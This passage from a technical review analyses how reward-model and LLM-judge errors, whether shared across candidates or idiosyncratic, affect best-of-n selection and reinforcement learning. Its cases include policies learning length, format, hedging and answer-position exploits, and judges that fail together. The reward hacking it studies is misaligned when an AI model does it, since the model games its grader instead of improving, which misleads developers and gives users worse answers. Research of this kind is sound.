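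A second version of the guarantee replaces the assumption about tails with a fixed range of scores and a variance estimated from labeled pairs. One math task had only 80 pairs, and there it guaranteed nothing beyond what the range of scores already implied. A useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs, by the paper's estimate.

Their tests on real reward models fit the averaging formula. When measured against a held-out reward model, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidates from each of two small language models, using all four reward models instead of one reduced the winner's overestimate from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The shortfall in quality shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively.

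On 120 grade-school math problems with 32 candidate answers each, selecting by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than selecting by a single model did on average. At least one candidate was correct on 37% of the problems. More elaborate ways of weighting the five models did not clearly improve on the mean.

### Correlated errors among language-model judges

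Judges from different companies still share many errors, though one might expect them to err more independently than reward models trained on the same data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

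These correlations come from single items, some of which are hard for every evaluator. Comparisons of two answers to the same prompt are closer to best-of-n, because any offset the prompt adds to both scores cancels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors on such pairs. Ten judges, made from five open models with two instruction styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

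Lower correlation between judges doesn't always make a panel more accurate, however. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was correct less often than that of the three frontier models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%). On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

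Evaluators with different designs can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over permitted verdicts and writes no reasoning. On the errors Jev was most confident about, ordinary language-model judges made the same mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Part of this overlap may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but nobody had told the models about.

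The average correlation among judges can also make a panel look more independent even when a group of its judges fail together. Hossain and colleagues artificially reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges that tend to favor an answer for its position already supported the rejected answer. With a fifth of the labels reversed, the average correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would make the ten judges equivalent to 6.0 independent ones rather than 3.4. Yet 21% of the decisions backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were now wrong.

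### Measuring correlation on the answers that win

The correlation between evaluators' errors on ordinary answers is a poor guide to their errors on the answers that optimization finds. In the earlier example, 2% of candidates are exploits with a true reward of −2 and a score of 6. Suppose five evaluators all give the exploits a 6 but make independent errors, with a standard deviation of 1, on all other answers. On a sample without exploits, their error correlation is zero, and the averaging formula predicts a true reward of 2.14 for the highest-scoring of 64 candidates. The actual figure is −0.86, hardly better than the −1.00 with a single evaluator. If only one of the five overrated the exploits and the others scored them correctly, an exploit's average score would be −0.4 and it would almost never be selected.

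The errors a policy learns to exploit also depend on the reward it is trained on. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarizer against one reward model, different reward models' rankings of its summaries agreed less and less, especially when those models were built from different pretrained models. The summarizer had learned to exploit errors peculiar to the reward model used in training. Training against an ensemble reduces the reward for exploiting such errors, but the policy can still exploit errors that all the members share, such as overrating lists.

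*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tests this more directly by having Llama 3.2 3B, a judge from another family, score exploits found by training against other judges. Exploits found against two of the judges partly fooled Llama too, while those found against a third hardly did. The extent to which judges share errors therefore varies even among exploits, so a developer has to measure it on answers produced by selecting or training against the ensemble itself. This requires trusted labels, because a second judge can make the same error. Without such labels, a developer can penalize unusual answers, as the "caution" method does, since an answer can be unusual even when every evaluator scores it highly.

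## Experiments with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n picks an answer separately for each prompt and doesn't change the language model. Reinforcement learning uses the scores from thousands of prompts to update a single set of parameters, which the model then uses to answer all of them. One-off errors therefore tend to matter less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, while small errors that recur across prompts tend to matter more.

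### Why recurring errors add up

Suppose half of a model's answers contain a stock phrase that adds an undeserved 0.1 points to their score on every prompt. The gradient for making the phrase more likely is proportional to the average score of answers with the phrase minus the average score of answers without it. Other differences between the answers make this gap vary from prompt to prompt. If the standard deviation of that variation is 1, it is ten times the bonus on any one prompt. Averaging over 10,000 prompts reduces it to 0.01, a tenth of the bonus.

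Such a small bonus has little effect on selection. In the normal case with both standard deviations at 1, best-of-16 raises the phrase's share from 50% to about 53%. The optimal KL-penalized policy with η = 0.05, by contrast, multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.1/0.05), which raises its share to 88%.

The formula for that policy treats every answer to every prompt separately, so the policy also exploits one-off errors. Actual training samples only a few answers to each prompt, and the model's parameters affect many prompts at once, so the model has much less opportunity to learn these errors. Random grading mistakes slow training, but El Mansouri and colleagues proved that, under their model of training, accuracy stays above its starting level as long as the two error rates add up to less than one.

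Recurring patterns are also often easy to learn. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Lists to Emojis* that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its quality. The spread of lists in the ensemble experiments is one example.

A model can learn a bias during training that it didn't have before. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice math questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. Many of them then chose option A unusually often on questions with randomized positions, and their accuracy fell. This bias wasn't simply present in the starting models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that optimization amplifies biases but doesn't create them. That claim is compatible with these results because it is about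 where bias in the training signal comes from, not about the model's behavior.

### One exploit for many prompts

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, varied how often an error recurs while holding the grader's overall error rate fixed. The task is to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answers with one of 100 two-digit strings, so the researchers can calculate each answer's exact probability.

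For each prompt, the grader gives 1 point to the correct answer and to one wrong answer, called the exploit. At one extreme, each prompt has its own exploit, and at the other, all 64 prompts share the same wrong string. The grader's false-positive rate is the same either way, because it accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and the exploit share (the percentage of accepted answers that are exploits, averaged over prompts) was 12.8%.

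Neither best-of-n nor the optimal KL-penalized policy would change the exploit's share of accepted answers. Best-of-n picks at random among candidates that all score 1, and the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of the correct answer and the exploit by the same factor. Any change in the share must therefore come from the training process.

A policy-gradient step makes an answer more likely if it scores above the prompt's average and less likely if it scores below. With scores of 0 and 1, the average is the pass rate V. A prompt that accepts the exploit pushes it up with strength 1 − V, and a prompt that rejects it pushes it down with strength V. Suppose a share u of prompts accept the exploit, the model is equally likely to give it on every prompt, and shared parameters carry each push over equally to all prompts. The net push is then

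u·(1 − V) − (1 − u)·V = u − V

Sharing parameters can therefore either suppress or amplify an exploit. The model starts with a pass rate of about 0.48, so an exploit that works on 25% of prompts gets a net push of −0.23. One that works on 80% of prompts gets +0.32, but the push turns negative once the pass rate exceeds 80%. If an exploit works on every prompt, its push never turns negative. The formula does not include the false-positive rate.

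The formula covers only one of the ways in which prompts influence each other. Li and colleagues found that the others were about as large, so it predicts a direction rather than an amount. They compared the shared transformer with a policy that has separate parameters for each prompt, which removes all influence between prompts. The table shows how much the exploit share changed during training, in percentage points. (Adam is a standard optimizer that adapts the size of each step.)

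| Policy and training method | Each prompt has its own exploit | All prompts have the same exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10 | +3 |
| Shared, Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −10 | +60 |
| Shared, Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +21 | +87 |
| Shared, GRPO with groups of eight | −10 | +66 |
| Shared, plain gradient steps | −8 | +87 |
| Separate for each prompt, Adam | +16 | +16 |

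In the main experiment (first row), each doubling of the number of prompts with the same exploit raised the shared policy's exploit share by 1.77 percentage points. With separate parameters, the increase was only 0.28 percentage points. The shared policy's true accuracy fell from 97.4% when every prompt had its own exploit to 84.0% when all prompts had the same one.

At every learning rate where training converged, the exploit share rose with the number of prompts that had the same exploit. It is much less clear whether training raises or lowers the share from its starting value. With the common exploit, the ten runs behind the first row ended with exploit shares between 2% and 56%. The median was 11%, below the starting value. At the highest learning rates, training amplified even exploits that worked on a single prompt.

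The separate policy differs from a transformer in other ways too, so Li and colleagues also gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer. This reduced the slope from 0.0210 to 0.0019 under matched conditions. With the common exploit, the 64 copies were still 95.9% accurate.

Another experiment varied the number of prompts with the same exploit and the number of exploits per prompt, each over an eightfold range. It measured the change in the log odds of an exploit relative to the correct answer. The number of prompts explained 43% of the variance in this change, and the false-positive rate, which rises with the number of exploits per prompt, explained 12%. The 12% may be an underestimate, because the experiment held the total starting probability of all exploits constant, so each exploit was rarer when there were more of them.

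The outcome also depends on how much of the starting model's tendency to make a mistake falls on prompts where the grader accepts it. In the main experiment, the starting model gave each exploit mostly on such prompts. An exploit that the grader accepted on a quarter of the prompts had 68% of its total probability on those prompts, so training on the others pushed it down only weakly. With a starting model that gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every prompt, training suppressed that answer unless the grader accepted it on all 64.

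A KL penalty pulled the exploit share back toward its starting value. This helps when training would otherwise amplify an exploit. But when each prompt had a separate exploit, training suppressed the exploits, and a strong penalty removed that benefit, reducing accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues then tested two repairs on a grader that had both kinds of exploit. One removed the common exploit and the other removed the 64 separate ones, so each corrected the same number of grading errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, a gap of about 8 points. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. With separate parameters it was 6 points, so parameter sharing may account for little of the 8-point gap but probably accounts for most of the 38-point gap.

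The researchers planted these exploits in the starting model, and each exploit is a single string. In a large language model, the same kind of mistake might be a style of argument that looks different on every prompt. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as strong in that case.

### Errors that stop being shared

The split between b(x) and e(x, y) depends on the model that writes the answers, so training that model can move an error from one term to the other and back.

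Length bias is the standard example of a shared error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues) states that reward models usually favor longer answers regardless of quality. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) cites earlier work in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains from training against existing reward models.

Suppose a reward model gives one undeserved point per 100 words. The table shows a group of four equally good answers to one prompt at three stages of training.

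| Stage | Words in each answer | Shared error b | Idiosyncratic errors e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| First longer answer | 200, 200, 200, 300 | 2.25 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |
| Later | 300, 300, 300, 300 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

At the start, the bonus cancels, so training doesn't push the policy to change its answer length. When the policy happens to write a longer answer, that answer gets a positive advantage and the others get negative ones. Once the policy has learned to write 300 words every time, the bonus cancels again. Looking only at differences within groups would reveal no length error at the start or at the end, although the average score has risen by a point and quality hasn't improved. If the policy then happens to write a 400-word answer, the process repeats.

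*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process for formats. In many preference datasets, all the answers to a request for a technical article are technical articles, and all the answers to a request for an advertisement are advertisements. A reward model that overrates technical articles makes the same error on both answers in every training pair, so its loss can't correct the error. But during reinforcement learning, the policy may write a technical article when the user wants an advertisement, and the error then inflates the article's score but not the score of a competing advertisement. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase, but a reward model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15).

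### A test of the cancellation result

Wang and colleagues tried to remove this error by estimating an offset C(x) for each prompt and subtracting it from the score before training with PPO. Their network calculates C(x) from the prompt alone, before it processes the answer. According to the cancellation result, subtracting such an offset can't change the optimal policy or the expected gradient. The subtraction also can't remove a format bonus that only some candidates receive.

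The table compares Llama 2 7B before reinforcement learning, after training with an ordinary reward model, and after training with the offset method.

| Test | Before | Ordinary reward model | Offset method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 28.1 | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.3 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 38.8 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

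The offset method improved two of the four results by about two points, but it lowered a separate conversation score from 3.09 to 2.98. Combining it with a correction for length gave the best results and raised the conversation score to 3.67.

These gains don't contradict the cancellation result, because Wang and colleagues changed more than the offset. To learn C(x), they added a term to the reward model's training loss. For a pair of answers with scores r₊ and r₋, it is

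(r₊ − C)² + (r₋ − C)²

Even with the best possible C, which is the mean of the two scores, the term equals (r₊ − r₋)²/2. The term therefore penalizes the reward model for scoring two answers to the same prompt far apart, and this penalty changes idiosyncratic errors as well as offsets.

The changes in ranking confirm this, because subtracting the same number from both scores would leave their order unchanged. On a benchmark of answer pairs, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 74.0% in the chat category and rose from 52.2% to 55.4% in the reasoning category. In the advertising example, the new reward model ranked the advertisement first.

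Smaller gaps between scores also act like a stronger KL penalty, which may be why the TruthfulQA result stayed near its starting value. Removing offsets in advance can make PPO's gradients less noisy, since PPO otherwise has to learn to predict the offsets. None of the paper's comparisons separates these explanations. A direct test would train one policy with the new reward model's raw scores and another with the same scores minus C(x).

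Results from a similar method suggest that the improvement more likely came from the retrained reward model. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a loss term that pulls the average score in each training batch toward zero. Policies trained with their reward model wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate than policies trained with an ordinary one. The zero point has no effect on what a policy learns. Hong and colleagues attribute the gains to the new term keeping the reward model's internal numbers, from which the score is computed, from varying too much in size.

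### Noise between equally good answers

Many prompts have several equally good answers, and a reward model that scores them differently gives the policy something irrelevant to learn. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. In one example, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic (men's singles) −1.3 and Robert Farah (men's doubles) −19.3, although both answers are right. It gave Jack Sock, who didn't win, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

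The team tested four reward models on prompts with several acceptable answers, treating score differences of less than 10% of the spread as ties. The models ordered 93 to 99% of pairs correctly when one answer was right and the other wrong. But when the answers were equally good, they gave tied scores only 35 to 45% of the time. The test also counts all wrong answers as equally bad, which may make these figures too low. Standard benchmarks mostly miss this problem because they test pairs where one answer is better.

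GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify such differences, as in the earlier example of four equally good answers. Suppose the idiosyncratic errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every prompt, while the spread in true reward varies. Without the division, the errors contribute the same amount to the advantages on every prompt. The table shows how much they contribute with the division.

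| Spread of true reward | Spread of errors after division | Share of advantage variance due to errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

The division doesn't change the share in the last column (1 − λ), but it changes how much each prompt counts. When a prompt's candidates are nearly equal in quality, almost all the variation in their rewards is error, yet their advantages are as large as those of candidates with important differences.

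The original differences can be small. ArmoRM, the second reward model in the Wimbledon example, scored four correct answers 0.084, 0.042, 0.048 and 0.031. If these four made up a GRPO group, their advantages after division by the group's standard deviation would be +1.65, −0.47, −0.16 and −1.02. Dr. GRPO, a variant that El Mansouri and colleagues also study, leaves out the division, so the largest advantage would be only 0.033.

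Such errors would still tend to average out over many prompts if they favored a different feature on each one. But a reward model's errors depend on the answer's features, and Viswanathan and colleagues showed that a policy can learn them. They trained reward models mostly on pairs in which one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10 or 20% of pairs, the answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly".

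With 20% hedging pairs, policies first became better at following instructions and then worse, while hedging more and more. One policy's answer to a riddle was at first "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" and later contained "possibly" in almost every clause. With 10% hedging pairs, optimizing for hedging still reduced performance somewhat, but without a clear rise and fall.

One remedy is to treat scores as tied unless the difference between them is large enough to trust. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal numbers set to zero. The variation between the four scores indicates how uncertain they are. An algorithm then groups answers whose scores are probably close and replaces each score with the rank of its group. In the hedging experiment, this method kept performance on the main task from falling.

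The results with existing reward models are less clear. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with four reward models and tested it on three benchmarks. They report that grouping helped in 10 of 24 comparisons and never did significant harm. With ArmoRM and the stronger of two KL penalties, for example, accuracy on hard math problems was 45.1% with grouping and 20.8% without it, though the model had started at 47.2%. Each setting had only three runs, and their results sometimes varied widely. With another reward model, average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run failed, but they don't count this as a significant decline.

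### Harmful and harmless errors

Whether an error affects training also depends on how likely the starting model is to produce the answers involved. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed a simplified policy with a single prompt. In their basic case, each answer has its own adjustable number, or logit, which determines its probability. Under the policy gradient, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

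π(y)·(r(y) − V)

where V is now the policy's average score. An answer gains only if it scores above average, and common answers gain faster than rare ones. This leads to five classes of error:

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn the bad answer |
| A bad answer gets a middling score, and the model is more likely to write it than the best one | Harmful: training can stall on the bad answer |
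| A wrong score is below the starting model's average score | Usually harmless: the answer doesn't become more common (unless it is actually the best one, which then goes unlearned) |
| The starting model almost never writes the misjudged answer | Harmless for a limited training time |
| A mediocre answer scores too low, and the model is more likely to write it than the best one | Can be beneficial: training doesn't stall on the mediocre answer |

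A scoring error can also speed up training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The starting model writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. With perfect scores, the best answer's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42, about 18 times as fast. The policy soon writes almost nothing but the mediocre answer, and progress nearly stops. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer is above average, and the policy moves straight toward it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

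The same error would harm best-of-n. With 16 candidates, the best answer appears only 15% of the time. Otherwise the best choice is the mediocre answer, worth 0.8, and underrating it would make the system choose at random between it and answers worth −1.

Errors on rare answers are guaranteed to be harmless only if the starting probability of those answers is exponentially small in the length of training. In a long run, a policy can still find an exploit that was rare at first. The analysis also covers only one prompt, so it leaves out how shared parameters can spread an exploit from one prompt to another.

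Shang and colleagues used the classes to improve the usual accuracy test for reward models. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if all the rejected answers score below the language model's average for that prompt. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't consistently help.

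The paper also tests the danger of stalling in real training. For each prompt, a small language model had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. But in other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

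### Training and selection on the same five answers

Wahi compared selection with an idealized form of training, using a single prompt with five possible answers and two faulty scores. Score A overrates two rare answers, and score B overrates the most common one.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
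| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The starting model's average true reward is 0.31. Under score A, both methods first raise it and then lower it. Best-of-n reaches 0.68 with 8 candidates and approaches 0.10 with thousands, when answer 5 is nearly always selected. The optimal KL-penalized policy reaches 0.67 when η is about 0.17 and falls to 0.40 at η = 0.05, the weakest penalty in the comparison. Under score B, both methods lower average true reward from the start. Best-of-n reduces it to 0.18 with just two candidates.

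With score A, the two methods peak at almost the same KL divergence, between 1.1 and 1.2 nats. The optimal policy has the highest possible average score for its KL divergence. The extra divergence that reinforcement learning needed in Gao and colleagues' experiments must therefore come from the training process, which changes the model in ways that don't raise the score.

Wahi's third method roughly approximates rewriting a model's instructions. It can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Under score A, this limit protects the true reward, which ends at 0.60. Under score B, the true reward ends at 0.04 because the overrated answer was already common. Limits on optimization therefore offer little protection against errors on answers the model already gives often.

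### Removing one bias can strengthen another

When a reward model repeatedly rewards a feature by mistake, developers often penalize that feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* that optimization may then shift to another feature. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in an answer.

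The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

This doesn't show that the reward model overrates confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and 10% of the long ones and 90% of the short ones sound confident. A penalty that makes short answers about seven times as likely relative to long ones raises the share of confident answers from 50% to about 80%, even if confidence has no effect on the score. Caveats also make answers longer, so a length penalty may discourage them directly.

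Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a reward-model correction that works from one that shifts the bias or lowers true reward, even if the test uses the true reward of every answer in the set. The outcome depends on the answers that the policy writes after training, which the set may not represent. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift. They recommend measuring several features, along with correctness, on answers from policies optimized against the corrected score.

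These measurements also need to separate shared from idiosyncratic error. Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward model's reliance on a feature by fitting a linear formula to its scores. Adding a different offset to each prompt can change that estimate without changing the optimal policy. For example, if prompts that call for long answers also have high offsets, a reward model can appear to reward length even when length doesn't affect its scores within any prompt. They therefore also define a version that prompt offsets don't affect.
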